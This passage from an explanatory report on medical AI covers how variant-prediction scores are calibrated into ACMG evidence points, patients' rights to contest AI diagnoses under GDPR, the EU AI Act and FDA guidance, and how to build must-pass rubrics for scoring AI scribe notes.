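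| Moderate, for | +2 | 0.773 to 0.931 | 0.906 to 0.989 |
| Supporting, for | +1 | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 |
| None | 0 | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 |
| Supporting, against | −1 | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 |
| Moderate, against | −2 | 0.183 or less | 0.099 or less |

REVEL scores of 0.016 or less performed well enough to count as strong evidence against pathogenicity. But according to Bergquist and colleagues' summary, the recommendations let them count as moderate evidence at most.

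The developers' own cutoffs performed poorly as evidence of harm. AlphaMissense's developers suggested treating variants that score above 0.564 as likely pathogenic, but a score of 0.564 earns no points in variant classification. For an older tool, CADD, a score of 20 was supposed to indicate harm, but Pejaver and colleagues found that it is moderate evidence that a variant is harmless. In a population database, 65.1% of rare variants had a CADD score of 20 or higher, although only about 4% of the rare variants are likely to be pathogenic.

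After the 2022 recommendations, some geneticists worried that too many variants would receive strong evidence from computational tools. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked this in the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. The median was one variant with strong PP3 evidence per person, and nobody had more than four.

### Why a laboratory must choose its tool in advance

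A laboratory that wants to explain a patient's illness could run several tools and report the most alarming score. Suppose each of four tools wrongly gives evidence of harm for 10% of harmless variants. If their errors were independent, at least one tool would do so for 34% of harmless variants (1 − 0.9⁴). Real tools share data and methods, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%. The odds in the calibration are valid only if the laboratory uses the same single tool for every variant.

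Pejaver and colleagues therefore recommend that laboratories choose a tool before they see its scores, and preferably before they see any other evidence. Most should use one that can reach strong evidence for pathogenicity and moderate evidence against it, such as REVEL. Expert panels for particular genes may specify a different tool, but must also do so in advance. Requiring several tools to agree isn't a good substitute, because even when SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD all gave scores at their developers' cutoffs, the combination didn't reach the supporting level of evidence.

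### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying odds also assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, so a laboratory that counts the same information under two codes will overestimate the probability.

The clearest case is PM1, a criterion for variants in a critical part of a protein or in a spot where harmful variants cluster. Critical parts tend to stay the same across species, and many predictors rely on that pattern. If the man's variant earned 4 points for a strong prediction and 2 for its location, the total would be 6, just enough for likely pathogenic. Pejaver and colleagues recommend capping the combined score for the two codes at 4 points, so the variant would remain a VUS. They chose this cap as a precaution and call for further work on how much the codes overlap.

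A laboratory can count a variant's rarity separately and in full if it chooses a tool such as REVEL, which does not directly use how common the variant is.

Another laboratory's opinion can also lead to double counting, because it may rest on the same data. The 2015 rules had a criterion, PP5, for classifications from a reputable source, but Laner treats it as invalid. Laner's "first rule" for geneticists is never to adopt a classification uncritically, whether it comes from a paper, most databases or AI interpretation software, and always to look for the underlying evidence. In one of Laner's teaching examples, someone had called a variant likely pathogenic based on two criteria for and one against. The codes were written down, so the mistake was easy to find. Laner adds up the points and gets two, which makes it a variant of uncertain significance.

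### What the rules allow now

The 2015 guidelines remain the basis for classification. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that refines them, has added the calibrated score ranges. Mayo Clinic teaching slides (2026) encourage laboratories to use points instead of the old list of combinations.

The maximum weight stops a prediction from deciding a variant's classification alone only when the prediction suggests harm. On the Mayo Clinic scale, any total from −1 to −5 is likely benign, so a single supporting score is enough. This is because a variant that starts with a 90% chance of being harmless has a 95% chance after one point of evidence against pathogenicity. Pejaver and colleagues are slightly stricter for laboratories that use the old rules for combining evidence, where a moderate score alone could be enough. If the man's family history made the variant much more suspicious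 from the start, the chance that it is harmless would be lower than 95%.

ACMG, AMP, ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists are drafting a fourth version of the standards for classifying variants, which uses points. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had experts from clinical laboratories apply the draft to 30 variants. One missense variant had only predictive data, worth −1 point. All 26 classifications of this variant under the draft rules were likely benign, but 42% of the experts disagreed with that result.

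The draft may also raise the maximum on the harmful side. Another missense variant in the pilot scored 8 points on predictive data alone, which placed it in the likely pathogenic category, and only 8% of the experts disagreed. Biesecker and colleagues do not define predictive data, which might include more than a tool's score. If the final version keeps this result, predictions will no longer always need support from another kind of evidence.

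A third phase of testing began on July 14, 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen's calculator for the draft carries a warning that it is not for clinical use.

### Circular data

A tool looks better than it is if researchers test it on variants it learned from. Pejaver and colleagues removed the known training variants, including those used in building tools that combine other tools' scores. Bergquist and colleagues did not need to do this for AlphaMissense, because its developers had not explicitly trained it on ClinVar. But its training did use variants from gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population, as examples of harmless variants, and the calibration also uses gnomAD. AlphaMissense put a smaller share of gnomAD variants in the harmful ranges than the other tools did, and Bergquist and colleagues could not tell whether its training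 caused this.

Even after researchers remove a tool's training data, the tool may have influenced the classifications used to test it. For example, a laboratory might use a REVEL score to help classify a variant and submit the result to ClinVar. Researchers who later test REVEL against that classification are partly comparing REVEL with itself. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record the raw score and the exact version of the tool, which would let researchers identify such cases.

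### Genes, populations and versions

The same evidence leads to different probabilities of pathogenicity when the prior probability differs. The CAGI paper reports that 25% of rare variants can be pathogenic in some disorders, and uses 1% for screening people who seem healthy. Strong evidence, which multiplies the odds of pathogenicity by 18.7, raises a 25% prior to 86% but a 1% prior to only 16%. A laboratory that gives this evidence 4 points in both situations would reach the same total, even though the probabilities differ. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* warns that a single prior for the whole genome can assign the wrong strength of evidence in individual genes, and estimates separate values instead.

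The meaning of a score can also vary by gene. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that AlphaMissense worked well in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, with cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.75. Scores of 0.75 or more had average odds of about 7, which is moderate evidence, whereas the general ranges assign no points below 0.792. The method may explain part of this gap, because the average odds for all scores of 0.75 or more can differ greatly from the odds at exactly 0.75. Calibrating a gene separately requires many classified variants, so it is hardest for rarely studied genes, where laboratories have the least other evidence.

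Less is known about differences between populations. Bergquist and colleagues list the representativeness of their data as a limitation, and the recommended ranges are the same for patients of every ancestry. Good overall results could therefore hide poor ones for a population that ClinVar and gnomAD barely cover.

Finally, each score range applies only to one version of a tool and one calibration. Retraining a model can shift its scores, and the strength of evidence at the old cutoffs is then unmeasured. Recalibration can also change the cutoffs for an unchanged tool. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* recalibrated AlphaMissense with newer data and the 10% prior. That prior lowers the odds required for strong evidence from 33.5 to 18.7. A laboratory report should therefore name the calibration as well as the tool.

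### What free-text outputs would need

This method needs a score, and a language model's paragraph does not include one. The

sentence "The variant probably disrupts the protein" might be worth 4 points, 1 point or none. To weight such outputs, someone would have to limit the model to a fixed question with a few permitted answers, then measure how often it gives each answer when the claim is true and when it is false.

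Suppose a model reads the published papers on a variant and answers whether they show that it damages the protein. In a hypothetical test, it answers "yes" for 120 of 200 pathogenic variants (60%) and 6 of 200 benign ones (3%), so a "yes" is 20 times as likely for a pathogenic variant. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the lower end of the margin of error is about 10. The standard that REVEL had to meet uses that lower figure, so a "yes" would count as moderate evidence rather than strong.

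The team would also have to fix the model version, the prompt and the number of attempts, because rerunning the model until it returns "yes" is another way to pick the most favorable tool. The team would need to count cases where the model gives no usable answer. Bergquist and colleagues declined to recommend another predictor, EVE, partly because it had no scores for about half of the benign variants, which could have distorted the results.

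Overlap with other evidence would be harder to control for a language model than for REVEL. The model might base its answer on a paper whose authors relied on REVEL, or on an experiment the laboratory has already counted. The laboratory would have to trace each answer to its sources and give no extra points for evidence it had already used.

The closest existing example is *OtoVCE*, a system for variants linked to inherited hearing loss. It combines judgments from a language model with those from fixed rules, using the odds from Tavtigian and colleagues and a 10% prior. It does not use the language model when the rules alone give a probability of at least 99% or at most 10%. The formula converts a "strong" label into odds of 18.7, but those odds are justified only if the model's "strong" judgments are right often enough on variants it has not seen.

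Variant classification also has thousands of cases with accepted answers, which most treatment suggestions and proposed experiments lack. Laner's first rule is a workable default for these suggestions and experiments. The clinician or biologist gives no weight to the AI's paragraph itself, and instead finds and judges the study it cites.

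## Making an output open to challenge

A patient who receives an AI diagnosis usually can't look up the studies behind it or check the model's calibration. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) work out what information a patient needs to challenge the diagnosis.

### Explanation as a means to contest

Ploug and Holm start from a vague legal duty. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system profiles them. For a diagnosis, that could mean anything from a single statement that a machine produced it from health data to a full account of why no other diagnosis fits the symptoms better. Ploug and Holm think the explanation should tell patients enough to contest the diagnosis. A bare right to say "I disagree" is empty, so they ask for effective contestability, which includes the power to demand an adequate explanation.

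They argue that patients should be able to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis, and list 13 pieces of information this requires.

| Dimension | Interest at stake | Information the patient can request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Privacy and protection from harm | 1. The types of personal data the system used<br>2. The sources of those data |
| Bias | Protection from discrimination | 3. The data that developers used to train the system<br>4. Who labeled those data<br>5. Which kinds of bias someone tested for |
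| Performance | Protection from harm | 6. How well the system performs<br>7. Which tests measured this<br>8. The key inputs behind the diagnosis<br>9. The alternative diagnoses and their probabilities<br>10. What would lead to a reconsideration |
| Division of labor | Protection from harm | 11. The AI system's part in the decision<br>12. The health professionals' part<br>13. Who is legally responsible |

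Hospitals must always tell patients when AI advice contributed to their diagnosis. They need not give every patient the rest of this information, since most will be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, but it must be available on request. Developers therefore have to supply it, and hospitals have to train staff to explain it. A patient who makes a plausible general case that the system is biased may also ask for an investigation of their own result, which could involve rerunning the system with altered inputs.

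In *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2021) extend the list to 14 items. They add that the right must be proportionate to the burdens it places on other people and must be an application of a more general right to contest medical decisions.

### Three claims about what this demands

Ploug and Holm claim that contestability requires less than full explanation, does not create a double standard for AI and doctors, and does not make AI systems less accurate.

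Whether contestability demands less than full explanation depends on what "full" means. *Contestable, Traceable and Bounded* compares contestability with simulatability, which requires that a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. No large neural network meets that standard, and contestability is clearly less demanding. Most of the 13 items are facts about how people built, tested and used the system.

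The key inputs (item 8) are harder to supply. *Walk the Talk?* found that a language model's stated reasons do not reliably identify them. A developer can get better evidence by changing one input at a time and recording whether the diagnosis changes. The list also suits image classifiers better than general language models, whose developers may not disclose their training data in useful detail.

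The claim about double standards is weaker. In 2020, Ploug and Holm argued that doctors are arguably black boxes too, because nobody can fully replicate their reasoning. They concluded that doctors should also face contestability requirements, but different ones, which they left for later work. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), however, they argue that a doctor can make every premise explicit and replicate the reasoning step by step, and they give this as one reason patients should have a special right against AI. These two descriptions of doctors' reasoning contradict each other. Different rules for doctors and machines may still make sense, but it's hard to judge whether the standards are equal until someone specifies the requirements for doctors.

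A developer doesn't have to replace an accurate model with a simpler one to make its outputs open to challenge, but the challenges can change the accuracy of the final decisions. Suppose patients contest 20 wrong diagnoses and 80 right ones, and reviewers reverse 15 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. The challenges have then removed 15 errors and added 20. A hospital can detect this only if it records how each challenge ended and what the correct diagnosis turned out to be.

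### Who challenges whom

Patients are not the only people with a reason to object.

| Challenger | What they need to see | Whom they address | What a successful challenge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own record and the 13 items in plain language | The clinician or hospital responsible for the diagnosis | Their diagnosis or treatment, and any wrong data about them |
| Responsible clinician | The inputs and their dates, the alternatives, and results for similar patients | Whoever issued the AI-assisted report, then the hospital's safety lead | The treatment decision, and a report that other doctors may rely on |
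| Laboratory colleague | Raw data, code, excluded samples and the AI agent's log | The researcher who accepted the result | The conclusion and every later analysis that used it |
| Outside auditor | Many cases with their outcomes, including cases nobody contested | The hospital's board, the developer or a regulator | The rules for using the system on all patients |

Clinicians may need an explanation more than patients do. Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, point out that doctors routinely rely on pathology and scan reports, some of which now involve AI, and may have no easy way to discuss a report with whoever wrote it. A doctor who can't do so may be unable to answer a patient's challenge.

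In a laboratory, a colleague needs data more than explanations. In the drug-screen example, the colleague could test the AI agent's choice by putting the 14 discarded samples back and repeating the analysis.

An auditor can find problems that individual challenges miss. One patient cannot tell whether a system overlooks cancer more often in people like her. Patients also have little reason to contest good news, so a system that wrongly reassures them may receive few complaints.

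### One contested diagnosis

In this invented case, a 46-year-old woman with dark skin has a mole on her calf. Her GP sends a photograph and a form to a skin clinic, where an AI system classifies the mole as harmless. A dermatologist confirms the result on screen. The clinic writes to tell her that AI contributed to the diagnosis and that she needs no appointment. The letter names a nurse who must answer questions within five working days.

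She calls to say that the mole has bled twice since her GP photographed it. The nurse logs the objection, reopens the case and collects the relevant information:

- Data: The photograph is seven weeks old. The form states "no bleeding," which was true when the GP filled it in.
- Bias: The developer's test set contained only 12 melanomas in dark skin, and the system detected nine of them. That is 75%, but with so few cases the margin of error runs from about 43% to 95%.
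- Performance: The system detected 94% of all melanomas in the test set. It gave this mole a 1% probability of being a melanoma. Bleeding is one of the listed reasons to reconsider.
- Division of labor: The dermatologist saw the AI result before looking at the photograph, and is legally responsible for the diagnosis.

The nurse reruns the system with the corrected form, and the probability of melanoma rises to 4%. Suppose the clinic judges that catching a melanoma does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary biopsy does harm. The threshold for a biopsy is then 1/(50 + 1), or about 2%. The original decision was reasonable on the old data, but the new result justifies a biopsy. The 4% may also be too low, because nobody has tested the system properly on dark skin.

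A second dermatologist, who has not seen the AI result, examines the patient and removes the mole. The laboratory finds that it is harmless. The clinic's record reads:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Objection | The mole bled after the photograph. |
| Finding | Upheld. The clinic relied on an outdated answer. |
| Action for the patient | Examination by a second dermatologist, and a biopsy |
| Final diagnosis | Harmless mole. The AI classification was correct. |
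| Changes | Staff ask about bleeding again if a form is more than four weeks old. Patients with dark skin see a dermatologist until the developer supplies better data. |
| Reply | The lead dermatologist signed the findings and sent them to the patient. |

The patient was right that the evidence was out of date, and her objection exposed a gap in the system's testing that could affect other people. The clinic would still record her challenge as a failure if it counted only reversed diagnoses as successes.

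### A right to a second opinion

Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that everyone with an AI diagnosis should have a right to an independent second opinion, such as the examination by another dermatologist, and that the health system should arrange it. A second opinion lets patients look for errors and keep the benefits of AI, which they would lose if they protected themselves by refusing it altogether.

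Another AI system could supply a second opinion. Ploug and Holm note that a "locked" model, one that no longer changes, always gives the same output for the same data, so running it again does not help. A language model may give a different answer the second time, but that doesn't make the second answer independent.

A second system helps less the more it repeats the first system's mistakes. Suppose the first system misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients, and the second also has a 10% error rate. If their errors are independent, the second system will correctly diagnose roughly 90 of those 100 patients. If both learned from the same mislabeled images and share 60 errors, it will correctly diagnose only 40. A hospital can measure this overlap on past cases with known answers. Ploug and Holm leave open how independent a second system must be and who should pay for the second opinion.

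An output is also harder to challenge when time is short. Patients can currently get second opinions only for care that isn't urgent, and doctors are most likely to defer to a machine when they are in a hurry. A second AI system could respond quickly enough for urgent cases, but someone would still have to decide what to do when the two systems disagree.

Ploug and Holm also defend a right to be offered an AI diagnosis that no doctor can explain, if it is likely to be better than a doctor's. They think a second opinion and the information needed to contest the diagnosis may protect patients well enough. This is plausible for a system with good test results in similar patients. These protections would not have been enough for the woman with the mole, because the relevant test results did not exist.

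### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, safeguards include a right to express a view and contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a doctor genuinely reviews an AI diagnosis and then decides.

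If a doctor approves every output, the decisions may still count as automated under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another organization relies heavily on it. The case did not concern healthcare, so its effect on clinical scores is uncertain. Amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

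The EU AI Act adds two provisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. In any case, Article 14 helps the clinician who oversees a system but gives the patient no way to object.

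The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected people the right to ask the organization using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only Annex III uses, so it excludes a diagnostic system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

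The European Commission's examples of health-related systems covered by Annex III include software that assesses applications for healthcare, checks eligibility for screening, or ranks patients in an emergency department without diagnosing them. A tool that summarizes medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits is exempt if the official must also review the reports. This relies on the official noticing anything the summary left out. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft. AlgoSoc warns that such exemptions could let organizations classify a system as low-risk and avoid having to explain it.

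It's less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. White & Case notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a hospital might argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

The rules for medical devices could change again. In May 2026, lawmakers rejected a Commission proposal to exempt these devices from much of the Act, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Digital Omnibus, lets the Commission limit particular duties where product law gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) reports that a separate revision of the medical device rules is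 also pending.

### The FDA's test for clinicians

US law uses reviewability to decide which software the FDA regulates. The agency's interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance document. Software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces:

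1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart tracings and genetic sequences.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's chart or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

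For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving the professional a plain-language account of the software's purpose, inputs, methods, data and validation, along with relevant facts about the patient and any missing information. In one example the FDA finds acceptable, software suggests follow-up for lung disease based on a patient's daily steps and shows when they were measured. Showing the measurement date would also have revealed that the wrong apixaban dose was based on a weight recorded two years earlier.

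Another example that fails is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The label describes its purpose and intended patients, but the doctor can't see exactly which inputs it uses, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation. This missing information overlaps with Ploug and Holm's items on data, testing and key inputs.

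Failing the test leaves the software under FDA oversight as a device but doesn't ban it. Passing exempts it from device regulation, even if busy doctors never read the information it provides. Neither result gives a patient a right to contest anything.

Software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical." Tools that advise patients directly remain devices.

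The table applies the American and European rules to four types of system.

| System | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | FDA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a skin image, which a doctor reviews | Usually not covered | Not covered if high-risk only as a medical device | A device, because it analyzes an image |
| Treatment options for a doctor, taken from a chart and a guideline | Usually not covered | Not covered if high-risk only as a medical device | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
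| Ranking of emergency patients without a diagnosis | Covered only if the software effectively decides alone | Covered if the effect on the patient is significant | Likely a device if it guides urgent care |
| Refusal of publicly funded care, with no human involved | Covered | Covered | Not relevant, because it is not advice to a clinician |

The woman with the mole would therefore probably have no right to an explanation under either European article, and would depend on ordinary medical law and the clinic's policy. This supports Ploug and Holm's argument that rules about a system's overall risk cannot address every risk to a particular patient. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later commentary, led by Ploug, that calls for patient rights to an explanation, to consent and to a second opinion.

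### Explanations in NHS safety files

An auditor needs evidence collected before anything went wrong. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, already require safety files for health software. These include a hazard log, which lists what could harm patients and how staff control it, and a safety case, the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding explanations of AI models to these files. The proposal is not official NHS policy.

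It adds explanations at five points: when the team identifies hazards, validates the model, evaluates it with clinicians, justifies its release, and monitors it in use. In a simulated example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. The team finds that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count but gives little weight to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The team records this in the hazard log, adds data, retrains the model, and checks the inputs' contributions again. After release, the team monitors those contributions for changes.

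This gives an auditor something specific to contest, such as whether the retraining solved the problem. But sensible-looking weights do not prove that the model detects sepsis. Gigiu treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive," to be read alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. For language models, the framework also allows summaries of the model's own reasoning, which are weaker evidence.

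The sepsis example does not come from a live hospital, so it can't show whether the extra evidence prevents harm. The framework also gives patients no way to add to the safety file. A hospital could provide one by entering every upheld challenge in the hazard log, including cases like the mole, where the diagnosis was right but the process was faulty.

### Objections

Explanations may persuade people without informing them. A fluent account of a wrong diagnosis, for example, may make a patient less likely to object. Holm and Ploug reject the view, held by some ethicists, that an explanation succeeds if it produces trust. Suppose a doctor knows which facts about an AI system make patients trust it and which make them doubt it. If the aim were trust, the doctor should mention the reassuring facts and hide the others, which would be deceptive.

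The 13 items offer some protection because many of them, such as the age of a photograph or the number of test cases, are facts that someone can check. The protection is weakest for the key inputs, where a hospital might pass on the model's own explanation of its output.

Another objection is that patients lack the expertise to contest a diagnosis. Holm and Ploug respond by comparing patients to car owners. A mechanic knows far more about gearboxes than the customer and can fairly give a simplified explanation, but it would be wrong to refuse one or to dismiss what the customer says about how the car behaves. Patients also don't have to contest a diagnosis and can leave the matter to their doctor, just as car owners can leave the repair to the mechanic.

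The analogy works well for objections about data but less well for those about bias and performance. The woman with the mole needed no medical training to know that it had bled, but few patients could tell that nine detections out of 12 come from too small a sample, and those who could are probably better educated than average. Patients therefore need an adviser who can interpret the figures, and auditors who look for problems that no patient has raised.

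The last objection is that a right is useless if nobody has time to honor it. Ploug and Holm acknowledge the cost of collecting the information and training staff, but their papers do not estimate it. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital issues 50,000 AI-assisted diagnoses a year, patients contest one in 200, and each challenge takes two hours. The challenges would take 500 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job, not counting any new examinations or tests.

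The developer can write up the five items on training data, labeling, bias tests, performance and performance tests once for each version of the system, because they are the same for every patient. Staff then only have to look up the details of the case. A hospital should also decide in advance who replies to a challenge, by when, and who may reopen a diagnosis. If it can't spare staff to handle challenges, it should use the system only where a doctor reaches a diagnosis without its output.

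## Writing a rubric and scoring outputs with it

The patient's challenge about her mole tested one diagnosis. A medical practice that wants to know how often its AI scribe leaves out emergency instructions has to judge many notes by the same standard, and a rubric puts that standard in writing. Making one takes five steps:

1. Choose the cases.
2. Write criteria that a second expert can apply.
3. Give the criteria points, and decide which ones an output must pass.
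4. Test whether the rubric separates good outputs from bad ones.
5. Have people score the same outputs independently, and measure their agreement.

### Choosing the cases

A random sample of visits shows how often a scribe makes mistakes in ordinary work, but it may contain few of the cases that matter most. If doctors give an emergency instruction in 5% of visits, a random sample of 100 will include only about five. The practice can add visits chosen because they contain such an instruction. It should report those results separately, since an average over both groups would not describe the scribe's ordinary work.

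Developers can also have a language model invent consultations at very little cost. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, did this for some of their tests of Hyperscribe, a scribe made by Canvas Medical. Clinicians who did not know which cases were invented recognized them 86% of the time, often because the speakers never interrupted each other. A scribe that does well on such tidy conversations may do worse on real ones.

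Test developers often choose hard cases for public tests. OpenAI selected the 525 cases in *HealthBench Professional* (2026) from 15,079 examples, partly because they were difficult for its own current models. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese cases and excludes any on which three AI models together scored above 50%. Low scores on these tests partly reflect that selection, so they do not measure how often a doctor will get a poor answer.

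The cases may also come from the wrong place. *InclusionMed* (2026) combined five medical benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and identified a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks. Of those 338, 318 were American. A good result on these tasks is weak evidence that a model would work well in a Kenyan clinic, where the available drugs and guidelines may differ.

### Writing criteria that a second expert can apply

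Older scales for judging clinical notes use the same items for every visit. On the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a reviewer rates nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, from one to five. The chest-pain note might lose one or two points for thoroughness, out of a total of 45. The ratings can also depend heavily on the reviewer. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, cite an emergency department study in which reviewers using the PDQI-9 showed almost no agreement. A successor, the PDSQI-9, is for summaries written by language models.

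The alternative is to write criteria for each case. "The safety advice is appropriate" is a poor criterion, because two doctors reading the same note can disagree about what "appropriate" requires. A better one is "The note records that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns." The rubric should also settle the borderline cases its author can foresee. "Follow up if symptoms recur" should not count, because it turns an urgent warning into a routine one. Each criterion should cover a single fact, such as a drug or its dose.

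Zheng and colleagues gave every case 30 yes-or-no criteria. In a pilot, shorter lists missed important content and longer ones included too many minor details. About 42% of the criteria apply to a single case. The rest recur across cases, and some are general requirements, such as communicating clearly or including a suitable disclaimer. Across 11 models, answers met 60% of the general criteria but only 39% of those about the case's clinical content. A rubric with mostly general items would therefore have given the same answers much higher scores.

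### Why a total can hide a dangerous error

Suppose the practice writes a short rubric for the chest-pain visit. To score a note, it adds up the note's points and divides the sum by 18, the total of the rubric's positive points. The three notes below are invented. Note B records a normal heart tracing, although nobody did one.

| Criterion | Points | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
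| Records the instruction to seek emergency care if the pain returns | +10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Describes when the pain began and how long it lasted | +5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lists the patient's current medicines | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Contains an invented finding | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total out of 18** | | **8 (44%)** | **10 (56%)** | **10 (56%)** |

Notes B and C get the same score, but Note B is less safe. A doctor can see that Note C is incomplete, but a later doctor could read Note B and believe that somebody had already checked the patient's heart.

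Longer rubrics make the problem worse. If the practice adds 20 minor items worth three points each and note A satisfies them all, its score rises from 44% to 87% (68 out of 78), even though it still lacks the emergency instruction. Averaging over many notes also hides the error. If 95 notes are perfect and five are like the original note A, the average is 97%.

A must-pass item is one that a note has to satisfy whatever its total score. If the practice requires the emergency instruction and forbids invented findings, notes A and B fail. Note C passes, and a clinician can fill in what is missing. The practice should then report the pass rate separately from the average score. In the example with 100 notes, it would report that 5% failed, which is more useful than an average of 97%.

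A rubric should have few must-pass items, because each one adds a chance of failing a good note by mistake. If a scorer wrongly fails a good note on 2% of items, about 18% of good notes will fail a rubric with ten must-pass items (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A clinician's short list of dangerous omissions, drawn up in advance, is a sensible place to start.

The choice of scoring rule has a large effect in practice. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has AI agents carry out 100 tasks in a simulated patient record system. Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent passes the task only if it passes all of them. The ten leading models passed 86% of the checkpoints but only about 50% of the tasks.

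Zheng and colleagues use a milder rule. An answer that meets s of the 30 criteria scores

max(0, s − 9) / 21.

An answer that meets nine criteria therefore scores zero, one that meets ten scores 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. Under this rule, the score of GPT-5.2, the best model Zheng and colleagues tested, fell from 52.1% to 32.9%. They set the threshold at ten because physicians' answers met an average of 10.2 criteria. But any ten criteria count, so an answer can reach the threshold without including the most important instruction. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how serious an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

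### Testing whether the rubric separates good notes from bad ones

A rubric that looks sensible can still give a bad note a high score. Shah and colleagues tested for this before using their rubrics on Hyperscribe. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. An AI judge then scored both notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst one.

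The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and a little over half passed. The team used 1,646 of them, two per case from different clinicians. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%, partly because the team had already discarded the rubrics that failed to separate the two.

A rubric that passes the test reproduces its author's preference between two notes, but it may still miss dangerous errors, especially if neither note contained any. Some pairs were so similar that one clinician described looking for "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the test, which could lead to points for trivial details. All the weights are positive, so an invented finding doesn't lower a note's score unless another criterion covers it.

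The practice with the chest-pain rubric can run a more specific test by deleting the emergency instruction from a good note and scoring the note again. If the altered note still passes, the rubric needs rewriting.

### The Hyperscribe results

Clinicians reported spending a median of 18 minutes on each case. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50, while OpenAI's o3 model wrote one for about $0.02. The team can reuse a clinician's rubric for every new version of the software, which spreads out its cost. Producing and scoring the notes for each version cost about $3,600.

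The median score rose from 84% for the first version of Hyperscribe to about 95% for the last three. The first four versions included new prompts, guardrails and data formats, but their medians stayed between 83% and 84%. The increase came with the fifth version, when Canvas moved to newer foundation models, the general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Hyperscribe runs on. Shah and colleagues conclude that these models contributed more than their own changes to prompts and formats.

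Canvas evaluated its own product. Four of the authors were Canvas employees or contractors, and the company paid for the clinicians' work. The results are still worth considering, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on another company's scribe. Although the median score was 95%, a quarter of the notes in the fifth version scored 81% or less, and the published scores do not show how many of those lacked something urgent.

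The clinicians found it especially hard to write criteria for treatment plans, including changes in medication, follow-up appointments and orders for scans. One said the rubrics for these "tended to be very generic." This is a serious weakness because the emergency instruction in the chest-pain note belongs in the plan.

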